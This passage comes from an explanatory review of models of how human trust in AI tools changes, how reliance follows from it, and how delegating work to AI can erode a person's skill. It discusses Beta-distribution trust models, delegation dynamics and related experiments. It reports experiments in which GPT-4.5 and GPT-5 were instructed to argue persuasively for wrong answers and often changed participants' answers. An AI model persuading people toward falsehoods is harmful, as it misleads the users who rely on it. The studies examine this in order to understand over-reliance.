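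| 1,000 | 800, 200 | 805, 405 | 0.67 |

For a system with reliability $r$, Guo and Yang show that trust tends to

$$\frac{r\,w^s}{r\,w^s + (1-r)\,w^f},$$

which here is $0.8/1.2 = 0.67$. With equal weights it would be 0.8. The unequal weights therefore leave trust permanently below the system's reliability, however long the person uses it. (Whether this is a mistake depends on what trust means. A person who rates their trust at 67 out of 100 is not necessarily claiming that the system works 67% of the time.)

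In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, a decision aid's failures changed people's trust more than its successes did. The 75 participants tried to recognise pictures with the help of an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. After each of 40 trials, they learned whether their final answer was correct and then rated their trust. The larger effect of failures doesn't prove that people give them a higher weight. In the Beta model with equal weights, someone whose trust is 0.8 loses four times as much from a failure as they gain from a success, because they already expected a success. The weights themselves are better evidence, and Guo and Yang report that $w^f$ was larger than $w^s$ for most people in the experiment they analysed.

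In that experiment, 39 people controlled four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images, and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang estimated that person's starting values and weights from a few of their own reports, using the other 38 people's ratings to judge which values were plausible. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, lower than for the earlier models they tested. They also identified three types of participant: Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers. Judging by these names, the counting rule seems to suit some people better than others.

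The rule may also oversimplify experience, because the Beta model treats all successes alike. Yang and colleagues found that trust fell more after the aid failed if the participant's final answer was also wrong, and rose more after the aid succeeded if the participant would have been wrong alone.

As the totals grow, each new experience changes trust less. Suppose that after the 100 tasks in the table, an update makes the system perfect. The person would need to see 95 successes before their trust reached 0.8, while a newcomer starting at $(5, 5)$ would need 15. If people learn this way, long-time users will be slow to notice that a system has changed.

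The same property could explain a pattern in *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (Liu, Akash and colleagues, 2021). Participants watched recordings of an automated car passing through ten intersections and rated their trust after each one. On one route, the car braked smoothly at the first five intersections, braked late at the sixth and then behaved well for three more. Trust climbed more slowly after the error than before it. In the worked example, five successes raise trust by an average of 0.033 each, the failure lowers it to 0.59, and the next three successes add only 0.021 each. Liu and colleagues instead attribute the slower climb to participants realising that the car could make mistakes. Placing the error at the first intersection would distinguish the two explanations, since the order of events in the Beta model doesn't affect the final level of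 trust.

### Different rules for good and bad performance

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, allow for unequal responses by using two linear equations and switching between them:

$$T_{k+1} = \begin{cases} A_-\,T_k + B_-\,P_k + G_- & \text{if } P_k < 0, \\ A_+\,T_k + B_+\,P_k + G_+ & \text{if } P_k \geq 0. \end{cases}$$

Here $P_k$ is performance relative to expectation, so it is negative when the system has recently done worse than expected from its record. Further rules keep trust between 0% and 100%. Unlike the Beta model, this one gives recent events more influence than old ones, and trust keeps responding to new events however much experience the user has.

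Williams and colleagues had 51 people supervise a group of simulated robots that searched for survivors. Participants could change how widely the robots spread out, and they reported changes in their trust in steps of five percentage points. Williams and colleagues fitted the model to data from the first full session and tested it on data from the second. They then sorted participants into three groups by how much trust carried over under good and bad performance: 59.2% were "ambivalent", 32.6% "pessimistic" and about 8% "optimistic".

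The ambivalent group is the most informative. A shortfall in performance lowers its trust 2.7 times as much as an equal surplus raises it, because its performance coefficients are 24.2 for bad performance and 8.9 for good. This asymmetry doesn't appear in its two carry-over coefficients, which are nearly identical (0.998 and 0.997). The pessimistic group is harder to interpret. Both its performance coefficients are negative, so under either rule, better performance leads to *lower* trust at the next step. That would be odd, and it may mean that the equation has absorbed some other influence on these people's ratings.

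The optimistic group has only 4 people. The other two have 29 and 16, based on the reported percentages, which makes 49 in total, two fewer than took part. Williams and colleagues support their grouping by showing that the largest prediction error for any participant was smaller with the group models than with one model for everybody. But the largest error among four people will usually be smaller than the largest among fifty, whichever model is used.

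Liu and colleagues also found that participants fell into groups. The "confident" participants started with higher trust than the "skeptical" ones, lost it more slowly when the car braked late, and had more trust during the recovery. The two studies group people differently, so neither confirms the other's categories, but in both, a single curve for the average person describes many individuals badly.

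### From trust to reliance

Jeevanandam and Jain model trust $T$, perceived risk $R$ and mental workload $W$ in drivers of an automated car. Each follows its own first-order linear equation,

$$x_{k+1} = a_x\,x_k + b_x\,d_k + c_x \qquad \text{for } x = T, R, W,$$

where $d_k$ is 1 when the car is in a construction zone and 0 otherwise. Reliance $q$ is 1 when the automation is on and 0 when it is off. In the model, drivers leave it off only when their trust is too low, the risk seems too high and their workload is too light, all at once:

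$$q_k = 0 \iff T_k \leq \theta_T,\ \ R_k \geq \theta_R \ \text{ and } \ W_k \leq \theta_W.$$

The thresholds $\theta$ differ from driver to driver, so one can infer little about reliance from a trust rating of 0.6 without knowing the driver's threshold. If any one of the three conditions fails, the automation is on, so an overloaded driver may use automation that they don't trust.

Sixteen people drove a simulator whose automation never made a mistake, though nobody told them this. When Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to each complete drive, it met their accuracy standard for all three mental states in 9 drivers. For 13 drivers, it was right more than 80% of the time about whether the automation was on. Two of those 13 were easy to predict. The model's accuracy for them was 100%, but it predicted no switches, so they must never have turned the automation on or off during the drive.

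In a stricter test, Jeevanandam and Jain took the seven drivers whom the model fitted well in both respects, estimated the parameters from the first half of each drive, and predicted the second half. Accuracy for reliance was above 80% for four drivers and 67% for another. For the other two it was 41% and 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing on or off at random. One driver had reported no change in workload during the first half, so there was no data for estimating how that driver's workload changes.

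The models differ in what they track, as the table shows, but in all of them the AI system's behaviour follows its own course and only the person adapts. (Systems that plan around whether the user will stay engaged need a different kind of model.)

| Model | State | What changes it | Reliance | Period observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Moray (1992) | Trust | Plant output and faults | Not in the trust equation | 60 trials over three days |
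| Guo and Yang | Totals of good and bad experience | Successes and failures | Not modelled | 100 trials in about an hour |
| Williams and colleagues | Trust | Performance relative to expectation | Interventions depend on trust | Two sessions |
| Jeevanandam and Jain | Trust, perceived risk, workload | Difficulty of the road | On or off, by thresholds | One drive |

Jeevanandam and Jain assume that trust changes in the same way whether the automation is on or off. That is a reasonable simplification for one drive, but over longer periods a person who stops using a system may also stop learning about it. In the Beta example, suppose a person uses the system only while trust is at least 0.45, and sees how it performs only when using it. If the first task is a failure, which has a 20% chance, trust falls to 0.42. The person then stops using the system and sees no successes, so their trust stays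 at 0.42 indefinitely. Another person with the same threshold and better luck keeps using the same system, and their trust approaches 0.67.

Undeserved trust would not last in the same way, because people who trust a system too much keep using it and see its failures. But this holds only if they can recognise a failure.

### Growing trust in a writing assistant

In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) measured trust in a language model turn by turn. They asked 302 people to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words in half an hour, with GPT-4.1 available in a chat window. After each turn, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the model to support them and how confident they were of completing the task alone. Trust rose by an average of 0.111 points a turn, while confidence in working alone fell by 0.115. Participants averaged 4.67 turns, so each change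 amounts to about half a point over the session.

These slopes can't continue for long, because average trust was already 6.0 and at that rate would reach the top of the scale in nine more turns. Park and colleagues classed 76.5% of participants as stable, and found that trust increased mainly among people who had started with low trust. This finding is partly a result of the method, which only counted rises of at least two points, so nobody who started at 6 or 7 could be classed as increasing.

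If people decide whether to rely on an assistant by weighing trust against self-confidence, then rising trust and falling self-confidence would both push them towards greater reliance. However, participants with higher trust lost self-confidence more slowly. For someone one point above average in trust, the fall was about 0.077 points a turn. Everyone in the study had access to the model, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from using it, since people writing an essay under time pressure might lose confidence anyway.

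Participants received no feedback during the task on whether the model's help had made their essays better or worse. Their trust grew, but without any measure of whether that trust was warranted, the study cannot show whether they were becoming better at judging the model.

### Assistants that are always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) controlled how reliable the assistant was and whether people could find out. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor for up to five minutes each and answered again. In the first three experiments the advisor was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. It argued for the correct answer in all,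 half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and Jones and colleagues measured the switch rate, which is how often participants adopted its answer to that question.

| Experiment | Participants' confidence on the final question | Told the correct answers? | Switched: assistant previously always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
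| 1 (123 students) | Low | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | Low | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | High | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | High | No | 38% | – | 48% |

The assistant's record made a large difference with feedback but no detectable difference without it. Without feedback, experiment 3 showed a 10-point gap in favour of the wrong assistant, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Experiment 3 is the better test because Jones and colleagues randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not, whereas experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times. It is also more worrying, because every student had been confident and right on the final question, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer.

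In another part of experiment 3, students saw only a one-line hint naming the assistant's answer. With feedback, 25% switched if earlier hints had been right, compared with 6% if they had been wrong. Conversation was more persuasive than hints overall (42% against 17%), but on the main measure Jones and colleagues found no clear evidence that it increased the effect of the assistant's track record. Students may have learned only whether the assistant's answer was a good clue, which is roughly what the Beta model describes.

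Even with feedback, trust was not the only influence on reliance. In experiment 1, the always-wrong assistant persuaded 35% of the people it disagreed with in the fourth conversation and 61% in the fifth. Its record had worsened in between, so rising trust is an unlikely explanation. But participants' confidence in their original answers had dropped, from an average of 91% on the first four questions to 21% on the last. A model that predicts reliance from trust alone would wrongly predict a fall in reliance.

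The experiments also suggest that people start with high trust in language models and lose it when they see errors, rather than starting neutral and building trust up. In experiment 4, where all participants received feedback, GPT-5 won 83% of first disagreements, before it had any record, compared with 50% for human advisors. After four correct answers it won 90%, which was not a statistically significant increase. However, GPT-5 argued for the true answer in most of the first disagreements but only half of the final ones. A fairer comparison, which Jones and colleagues made afterwards, shows a rise from 74% to 90%, so a good record may increase trust even when it starts high. Trust clearly fell after a mixed record, with GPT-5 winning only 55% of final disagreements when it had been right half the time.

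### Learning without feedback

All the models described so far in which trust responds to performance treat performance as a known input. When people can't observe performance, these models need an extra assumption about what people learn from instead.

They may learn nothing. In the Beta model, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ then keep their starting values, and trust does not change whether the system is excellent or useless. Experiment 2 is consistent with this, as switching showed no systematic change over the five conversations in any group. Participants were still somewhat sensitive to errors. When the assistant disagreed with them in the first four conversations, it won 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. At the end, those who had talked to the always-wrong assistant also rated it as mistaken somewhat more often. They seem to have resisted some false arguments,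 but without confirmation that they had been right to do so, they did not become more wary of the assistant.

A second possibility is that people count an answer as a success unless they notice something wrong with it. Suppose that the person in the Beta example notices a quarter of a system's errors. A system that is right 80% of the time will then appear to be right 95% of the time, and trust will tend to

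$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 2 \times 0.05} = 0.90.$$

Trust now ends up above the system's reliability, instead of below it as in the earlier result, even though the person still gives failures twice the weight of successes. To prevent that, the person would have to notice at least 56% of the errors. Trust in an assistant that was always wrong would settle at 0.60. Four conversations are too few to show whether people behave like this over months of use.

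Someone could also judge an assistant by how often it agrees with them. Jones and colleagues cite experiments by Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) in which people told good advisors from bad ones without feedback, apparently by using agreement. Whether this works depends on how much the person knows. If there are two possible answers, the person is right with probability $h$, the system is right with probability $r$, and their errors are independent, they will agree with probability

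$$hr + (1-h)(1-r).$$

A person who is right 70% of the time can expect to agree with a system of 80% reliability on 62% of questions, and with one that is no better than a coin toss on 50%. A person who is right half the time can expect to agree with any system on 50%. Jones and colleagues deliberately put their participants in this second position. They chose questions of which each person had got half right, and had the assistant agree with exactly half of that person's answers. The results without feedback therefore apply best to people who ask about things they don't know, which is a common reason to ask a chatbot, and an expert might do better.

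This clue is becoming less useful to the insurance analyst. If her claims have two possible classifications, the fall in her unaided accuracy from 70% to 64% makes her rate of agreement with the assistant 30% less sensitive to its reliability. She can also use this clue only on claims she still works out herself.

Her employer could restore the feedback by checking a random tenth of her claims and telling her the results. In the Beta model, her trust would approach the same level as with complete feedback, but over ten times as many claims. Waiting for complaints would cost less but be much less informative. Customers whose honest claims she rejects will probably object, but a fraudster whose claim she approves has no reason to report the mistake.

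## How can delegation raise performance now and lower skill later?

Trust models describe how a person's expectations of an AI system change, but most leave out the person's ability to do the job alone. The insurance analyst got worse at classifying claims alone while her results with the assistant stayed the same. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) model how this can happen and where it can lead. In their model, people lose skill when they hand tasks to the AI system, and they hand over more when it does better than they do.

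The model tracks a person's skill, $\theta$, and their delegation, $p$, which is the share of tasks that the AI system does instead of them. Both run from 0 to 1. Only the person adapts, while the AI system's skill $\theta_a$, the kind of task, and the speeds of learning and forgetting stay fixed. Huang and Vishnoi motivate the model with experiments in which people did better with AI and worse once it was gone, but they do not fit the model to those experiments, so its unit of time could be a week or a year.

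### Loss, skill and delegation

Performance loss on a task is $(1-\theta)^2$ if the person does it and $(1-\theta_a)^2$ if the AI system does. For insurance claims, loss can stand for the share of claims that come out wrong. Someone who gets 64% right alone then has a loss of 0.36 and a skill of 0.4. An AI system with a skill of 0.5 gets 75% right, and one with a skill of 0.8 gets 96% right. Averaged over all tasks, the loss is

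$$L = (1-p)(1-\theta)^2 + p\,(1-\theta_a)^2 .$$

The skill equation sets practice against disuse:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \theta(1-\theta)\Big[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta\,p\,\theta\Big].$$

The first term in the bracket represents practice. It is larger when people do more tasks themselves and when they have more left to learn, because people in this model learn from their mistakes. The second term represents disuse. It grows with delegation and with the amount of skill there is to lose, and the decay rate $\Delta$ sets its strength.

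Huang and Vishnoi derive both terms by assuming that skill changes in the direction that reduces a function. Practice reduces $(1-\theta)^2$, whose slope gives the $(1-\theta)$ in the equation, and disuse reduces $\theta^2$, whose slope gives the $\theta$. (Both slopes also contain a factor of 2, which is removed by rescaling time.) The factor $\theta(1-\theta)$ in front keeps skill between 0 and 1. It also makes complete beginners learn very slowly, but Huang and Vishnoi chose it for mathematical convenience and do not claim that people learn in exactly this way.

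People adjust their delegation by comparing results:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \kappa\,p(1-p)\Big[(1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2\Big].$$

The bracket is the person's loss minus the AI system's, so delegation rises when the AI system does better than the person and falls when it does worse. The constant $\kappa$ sets how fast habits change compared with skill. The equation does not include future skill. A person who follows it improves immediate results at every step but may lose skill as a side effect.

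### If delegation stays fixed

Suppose that the analyst's employer decides how many claims she may hand over. Her skill then stops changing when practice and disuse balance, which happens at

$$\theta^\infty = \frac{1-p}{1-p+\Delta p}.$$

Huang and Vishnoi use $\Delta = 2$ in their illustrations. At that rate, someone who delegates 30% of tasks ends up with a skill of $0.7/1.3 = 0.54$. Delegating 10% gives 0.82, and delegating half gives 0.33. The person's starting skill doesn't affect these results unless it was exactly zero. Every level of delegation causes some loss of skill, but the person isn't stuck at the lower level. If the employer later cuts delegation from 50% to 10%, skill climbs from 0.33 to 0.82.

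### If delegation adapts

Now let the analyst choose. Picture each possible state as a point in a square, with skill on the horizontal axis and delegation on the vertical axis. The formula for $\theta^\infty$ traces a falling curve across this square. Skill rises at points below the curve and falls at points above it. There is also a vertical line at $\theta = \theta_a$. Delegation rises to the left of the line, where the AI system is better, and falls to the right. The line and the curve cross once, at

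$$\theta^\dagger = \theta_a, \qquad p^\dagger = \frac{1-\theta_a}{1-\theta_a+\Delta\theta_a}.$$

This $p^\dagger$ is the fixed level of delegation at which a person's skill would settle at the AI system's. With $\Delta = 2$, it is 0.33 for an AI system with a skill of 0.5, and 0.11 for one with a skill of 0.8.

The line and the curve divide the square into four regions. In the top-left region, skill falls and delegation rises. The state cannot leave this region, because falling skill pushes it back in at the right-hand edge and rising delegation pushes it back in at the lower edge. Anyone there ends up delegating everything and approaching zero skill. The state cannot leave the bottom-right region either, but there skill rises towards 1 and delegation falls towards 0. In the other two regions, the state moves towards the crossing point. It reaches that point only if it starts on one particular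 curve, and otherwise it enters the top-left or bottom-right region.

A *saddle* is a point that attracts states on one curve and repels all others. That curve is the border between two basins of attraction, and Huang and Vishnoi prove that it rises from the bottom left corner of the square to the top right. The more skill people have, the more they can delegate without ending up in the low-skill basin.

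The state can't cycle. It can't leave a trap once it enters, so a cycle would have to stay within one of the other two regions. Skill only rises in one of them and only falls in the other, so the state could never return to its starting point.

Huang and Vishnoi prove this with a more general method, the Bendixson-Dulac criterion. They divide both rates of change by $\theta(1-\theta)p(1-p)$, which alters how fast states move but leaves their paths the same. At the new speeds, every small patch of states spreads out at the rate

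$$-\frac{(1-p)+\Delta p}{p(1-p)},$$

which is negative everywhere inside the square, so every patch shrinks. If there were a cycle, the states inside it could never cross it, and the area they fill would have to stay constant. The two facts contradict each other, so there is no cycle.

### Three people with the same skill

The figures below come from solving the equations numerically with $\Delta = 2$ and $\kappa = 3$, Huang and Vishnoi's default values. Everyone starts with a skill of 0.4. Each cell gives skill, then delegation.

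| Time | AI skill 0.5, starts at 30% | AI skill 0.5, starts at 20% | AI skill 0.8, starts at 20% | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.43, 0.41 | 0.50, 0.25 | 0.41, 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.58, 0.19 | 0.18, 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.11, 1.00 | 0.76, 0.03 | 0.07, 1.00 | 0.89 |

The people in the first two columns differ only in how much they delegate at the start. The one who starts at 20% overtakes the AI system at about time 2 and then gradually stops using it. The one who starts at 30% also improves at first, but never catches up with the AI system. Someone who measured only their skill at time 2 would find that both had improved.

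The person in the third column starts in the same state as the one in the second but has a better AI system, and loses nearly all their skill. The lower saddle suggests that this could happen, but it is direct evidence only about states near it. Huang and Vishnoi prove more generally that raising the AI system's skill never raises the border at any level of human skill, and that for any starting state with some delegation, there is an AI system good enough to put that state on the border. Under their approximate formula for the border, the highest safe level of delegation for a person with a skill of 0.4 falls from about 24% to about 1.5% when the AI system's skill goes from 0.5 to 0.8.

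Faster forgetting lowers the border everywhere. Faster adjustment of delegation lowers it for people less skilled than the AI system, because they hand tasks over sooner, but never for people who are more skilled.

### Gains first, losses later

Delegation immediately improves the accuracy of the person in the third column. At time 0, 70% of their claims are correct, compared with 64% for the person without AI. At time 1 the two are almost level, at 79% and 78%. By time 2 the person without AI is ahead, with 86% against 83%, and at time 10 they are still ahead, with 99% against 96%. The assisted person's results improve throughout, so an employer who saw only these results would see no sign of a problem.

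Huang and Vishnoi prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI system and delegates at all will eventually be overtaken like this by the person without AI. At some point, the person without AI becomes more skilled than the AI system. From then on, they do better on every task, because they are better than the AI system at the tasks the assisted person delegates and better than the assisted person, who has practised less, at the rest. Any advantage from assistance ends by that point, if not earlier.

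The latest possible time has an exact formula, because the skill equation without AI is simple enough to solve:

$$t^* = T(\theta_a) - T(\theta_0), \qquad T(\theta) = \ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} + \frac{1}{1-\theta},$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting skill. For a start at 0.4, it is 0.7 when the AI system's skill is 0.5, 5.1 when it is 0.8, and 21.7 when it is 0.95. Better AI systems can therefore make the period of apparent gain much longer, and a trial that ends within it would favour assistance.

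The theorem also covers people who keep their skill. In the high-skill basin, the assisted person approaches perfection too, but always stays slightly behind the person without AI. AI can never leave anyone permanently better off in this model, because it is built on the assumptions that delegating teaches people nothing and that people who practise eventually become perfect.

### What the result assumes

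The most important assumption is that people can reach perfection. People have a reason to stop delegating only if they can outperform the AI system, and this assumption guarantees that they can whenever the system's skill is below 1. As the system's skill approaches 1, the high-skill basin shrinks to nothing.

Suppose instead that human skill has a ceiling and the AI system performs above it. Delegation then always rises, and everyone who delegates at all ends up in the low-skill state. But there is no long-term loss in performance, because the AI system's work stays better than anything the person could have done alone. The person loses only independent skill. How serious this is depends on how often people have to work without the AI system or correct its mistakes, and the model includes neither.

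Convenience has a similar effect. Huang and Vishnoi note that loss can include time and effort as well as accuracy, but a fully skilled person in their equations has no loss, as if expert work took no effort. Suppose that handing over a task saves effort worth $b$ in units of loss. If $b$ is larger than $(1-\theta_a)^2$, even a perfect worker will delegate more and more, so the high-skill equilibrium is no longer stable. For an AI system with a skill of 0.8, this threshold is 0.04, which means that the person values the effort saved on 100 claims about as much as avoiding four mistakes.

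The main analysis also exaggerates the danger by assuming that unused skill decays to zero, where loss is 1 and every answer is wrong. At time 10, the person in the third column would get only 14% of claims right alone, although tossing a coin would get 50% right on claims with two possible answers. In the general version of the model, people return to a default skill $\theta_d$. Setting it at the level of a coin toss, 0.29, moves the saddle from 0.33 to 0.55 for the weaker AI system and from 0.11 to 0.16 for the stronger one. There are still two basins, but the safe amount of delegation depends heavily on the default skill.

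The main model represents skill as a single number. Huang and Vishnoi also simulate a person with two skills that fade at different speeds, and again find two long-run outcomes. But both skills get practice from the same tasks and lose it through the same delegation, so the simulation can't represent someone who gets worse at classifying claims but better at spotting an AI system's mistakes. The model also can't represent the analyst in week one, who worked out each claim and then checked the assistant's answer, because it allows only doing a task or handing it over.

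Finally, the delegation equation assumes that people always know how well they and the AI system are doing. If nobody tells them whether an answer was right, they may have no reason to stop delegating even once they outperform the AI system.

### Misjudged AI systems and other variants

In one variant that covers this kind of error, people decide how much to delegate using a *perceived* AI skill, while the true skill determines the results. Suppose the person in the third column has an AI system with a true skill of 0.5 but believes it to be 0.8. Their skill and delegation follow the same path as before, because both depend only on what they believe. But at the end, 75% of their claims are right instead of 96%. Underestimating the AI system has the opposite effect on the basins and favours practice. This variant keeps the perceived skill fixed, so it leaves out the learning that trust models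 describe.

In another variant, people learn by studying the AI system's output. An extra term of strength $\beta$ pulls their skill towards the AI system's whenever they delegate. The saddle stays where it was, but people who delegate everything now keep a skill of

$$\theta_{\text{low}} = \frac{\beta\,\theta_a}{\beta+\Delta}.$$

With $\Delta = 2$ and an AI skill of 0.8, this is 0.27 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.40 for $\beta = 2$. Huang and Vishnoi emphasise that the low-skill outcome remains. The variant also weakens their theorem about long-term losses. The proof requires that delegation never speeds up learning, but with $\beta = 2$, people whose skill is below 0.2 learn faster by delegating than by practising. The extra term also pulls people who are more skilled than the AI system down towards its level.

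If the AI system's performance varies between tasks, the same equations hold with $\theta_a$ replaced by an effective skill. An AI system that is perfect on three quarters of tasks and useless on the rest has an average loss of 0.25, so its effective skill is 0.5. This assumes that people delegate at random. Someone who knew which tasks the AI system could do would delegate those and keep practising the others.

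Huang and Vishnoi also let the AI system improve over time. The border then keeps moving down, and a person who was below it can end up above it without changing their habits. Their rule raises AI skill to 1, so the high-skill basin eventually disappears. In further simulations, they add random noise to the delegation equation or make the quality of the AI system's work depend on the user's skill, and there are still two outcomes. This shows that the result doesn't depend on the exact formulas. But the simulations all assume that delegation reduces practice and that poor performance increases delegation, so they can't show whether people behave that way.

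### Moving the border

Huang and Vishnoi propose three interventions that each move the border so that more people keep their skill. They have simulated the interventions but not tried them on people.

One intervention is to make people more cautious, so that they respond $\alpha$ times as strongly when the AI system does worse than they do. In simulations with $\alpha = 2$, the high-skill basin grows. But the change affects only people who are already better than the AI system, so the equations and the basin's border stay the same to the left of the saddle. Greater caution therefore doesn't help beginners, who have the least room to delegate safely.

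Another option is to add a penalty $\lambda$ to delegation, for example through extra steps or rewards for practice. In the delegation equation, this has the same effect as making the AI system worse. With a penalty of 0.21, a person treats an AI system with a skill of 0.8 as if it had a skill of 0.5, because $0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25$. The person in the third column would then follow the path in the second column and keep their skill, but give up some of the early improvement in their results.

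The third is a penalty for AI-generated work in settings such as schools, where delegation may be against the rules. A teacher detects such work with probability $q$ and then counts its loss as $1-\theta_a$ instead of $(1-\theta_a)^2$. The penalty works less well as AI improves. Even if the teacher always detects AI-generated work, an AI system with a skill of 0.8 is as attractive as an unpenalised one with a skill of 0.55. An AI system with a skill of 0.95 is as attractive as an unpenalised one with a skill of 0.78, and a perfect AI system would carry no penalty.

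A more drastic measure would be to take the AI system away. In this model, skill never quite reaches zero, so it can recover. The person in the third column would need about 2.8 units of practice to get from 0.07 back to 0.4. Whether skill can recover depends on the equations a modeller chooses. In the otherwise similar model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), someone whose capability has fallen to zero can't relearn.

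Testing the model would require giving people randomly chosen tasks to do alone, because the tasks they choose to do themselves may be the easy ones. Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate the model's constants from such data, but they demonstrate the procedure only with synthetic numbers.

### When AI can also raise ability

Jolakoski and colleagues model broader abilities over decades, and allow AI to strengthen them as well as weaken them. Let $X$ be fluid intelligence and $Y$ crystallized intelligence, on a scale like that of IQ tests, where 100 is average and 15 points are one standard deviation. Then

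$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \mu_x + (\beta_x + \omega_x H)\,X + (\gamma_{xy} + \omega_{xy} H)\,Y,$$

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = \mu_y + (\beta_y + \omega_y H)\,Y + (\gamma_{yx} + \omega_{yx} H)\,X .$$

The constants $\beta_x$ and $\beta_y$ are negative, so each ability tends to fade. The constants $\gamma_{xy}$ and $\gamma_{yx}$ are positive, because knowledge supports reasoning and reasoning helps people acquire knowledge. The $\mu$ terms are steady inputs from elsewhere. $H$ runs from 0 to 1 and increases with the ratio of machine capability to human ability. Each $\omega$ sets the strength and direction of AI's effect on one of the four links.

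Without AI, the equations settle at $X = 87.7$ and $Y = 104.5$. Jolakoski and colleagues measure decline and improvement from these values, having chosen the constants to resemble ordinary ageing between 20 and 60. Machine capability affects human ability and also depends partly on it. But the model has no variable for delegation. A capable AI system affects everyone in it, so the model can't show what would happen to someone who decided to use AI less.

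Changing any one link by half its original strength moves both abilities in the same direction, because each supports the other. The more interesting case is when AI does harm and good at once. Suppose that it makes fluid reasoning fade faster, by a fraction $n$ of the original rate at full strength, but also increases what reasoning contributes to knowledge, by a fraction $g$. The outcome depends only on how $g$ compares with $n$:

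| Condition | Fluid reasoning | Knowledge | Example with $n = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g < n$ | Falls | Falls | $g = 0.25$: −5.8, −4.1 |
| $n < g < 1.89n$ | Falls | Rises | $g = 0.70$: −2.1, +3.4 |
| $g > 1.89n$ | Rises | Rises | $g = 1.20$: +2.3, +12.2 |

Knowledge benefits first. Reasoning needs a larger $g$ because it recovers only when knowledge has risen enough to support it. The number 1.89 is $\beta_x\beta_y/(\gamma_{xy}\gamma_{yx})$, the strength of fading relative to that of mutual support, so it depends on the constants chosen for ageing. The values of $\omega$ are simply ones that Jolakoski and colleagues tried out. The model shows what improvement would require but provides no evidence on whether AI meets that requirement.

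### Sudden loss and slow cycles

Jolakoski and colleagues find two ways in which the equilibrium can fail. One is a *saddle-node bifurcation*, in which a stable equilibrium and a saddle merge and vanish. This can happen when AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge, which supplies 87% of what maintains knowledge in the model. As that contribution weakens, knowledge falls, and reasoning falls too because it depends on knowledge. The machine's capability then grows relative to the person's, which weakens the contribution further.

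The main example sets $\omega_{yx}$ to −1.5 times the original link and gradually raises the part of machine capability that doesn't depend on people. The equilibrium disappears when that part reaches 11.98 on the model's scale, and beyond this threshold no equilibrium with positive knowledge exists. By then $X$ is 51 and $Y$ is 33, and AI has removed about 64% of the contribution. The warning sign is that recovery from a small disturbance slows as the system approaches the threshold, with its time scale growing from 28 to 431 years.

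The threshold is uncertain. With the standard constants, and if AI weakens no other link, $\omega_{yx}$ has to be at least 1.23 times as strong as the original link to produce a saddle-node. If the steady input $\mu_y$ supplied none of the support for knowledge, 0.89 times would be enough, but if it supplied 30%, $\omega_{yx}$ would have to be 1.87 times as strong. Jolakoski and colleagues acknowledge that data on ageing do not show what share $\mu_y$ supplies. Weakening only the opposite link, from knowledge to reasoning, can also produce a saddle-node, but $\omega_{xy}$ then has to be about 2.6 times as strong as that link.

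In a *Hopf bifurcation*, the equilibrium becomes unstable and a repeating cycle takes its place. Huang and Vishnoi's model can't produce one because delegation lowers skill and low skill raises delegation, so the two influences reinforce each other. A cycle needs influences that oppose each other. In Jolakoski and colleagues' model, this happens when AI reverses one link so that knowledge reduces reasoning, perhaps because people look up answers instead of working them out. More reasoning then builds knowledge, which lowers reasoning. Knowledge eventually falls too, and reasoning recovers. These swings normally die out. They persist if AI also reverses the natural fading of reasoning, so that reasoning reinforces itself almost as strongly as it used to fade. This requires an $\omega_x$ of about twice the original rate of fading.

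One such cycle lasts 31.5 years, with fluid reasoning moving between 8.6 and 42.6 and crystallized knowledge between 25.9 and 60.9. A score of 8.6 is six standard deviations below average, and Jolakoski and colleagues treat only scores from 40 to 140 as interpretable. They found no cycles when they searched within that range and limited every AI effect to twice the size of the original link.

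## Has such skill loss been observed, and is it irreversible?

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a forgetting term lowers a person's skill whenever they delegate. Several studies have found that people who used AI later did worse without it, but most of these studies don't test that term. A person can end up less skilled than others by losing skill or by gaining less than the others did. In week six, the insurance analyst was 8 points below her colleague because she had lost 6 points of skill and missed 2 points of progress. Testing both of them only in that week would not have shown how much of the gap was lost skill.

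### Skills that never formed

The best-known experiment is about failing to gain skill rather than losing it. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) had nearly a thousand high-school students practise mathematics with GPT Base, an ordinary chat version of GPT-4; with GPT Tutor, which gave hints but not answers; or without AI. According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, the GPT Base students solved 48% more practice problems correctly than the students without AI, and the GPT Tutor students 127% more. Bastani and colleagues found that on a later test without AI, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than those who had never had access, while the GPT Tutor students scored about the same as those without access.

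The test covered the topic that the students were still learning, so they had little established skill to lose. Even without any forgetting, students who let GPT-4 solve their practice problems would have learned less. The result supports the models' assumption that people learn by practising, but it doesn't test the forgetting term. The same is true of research on people who learn programming with AI, such as Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026).

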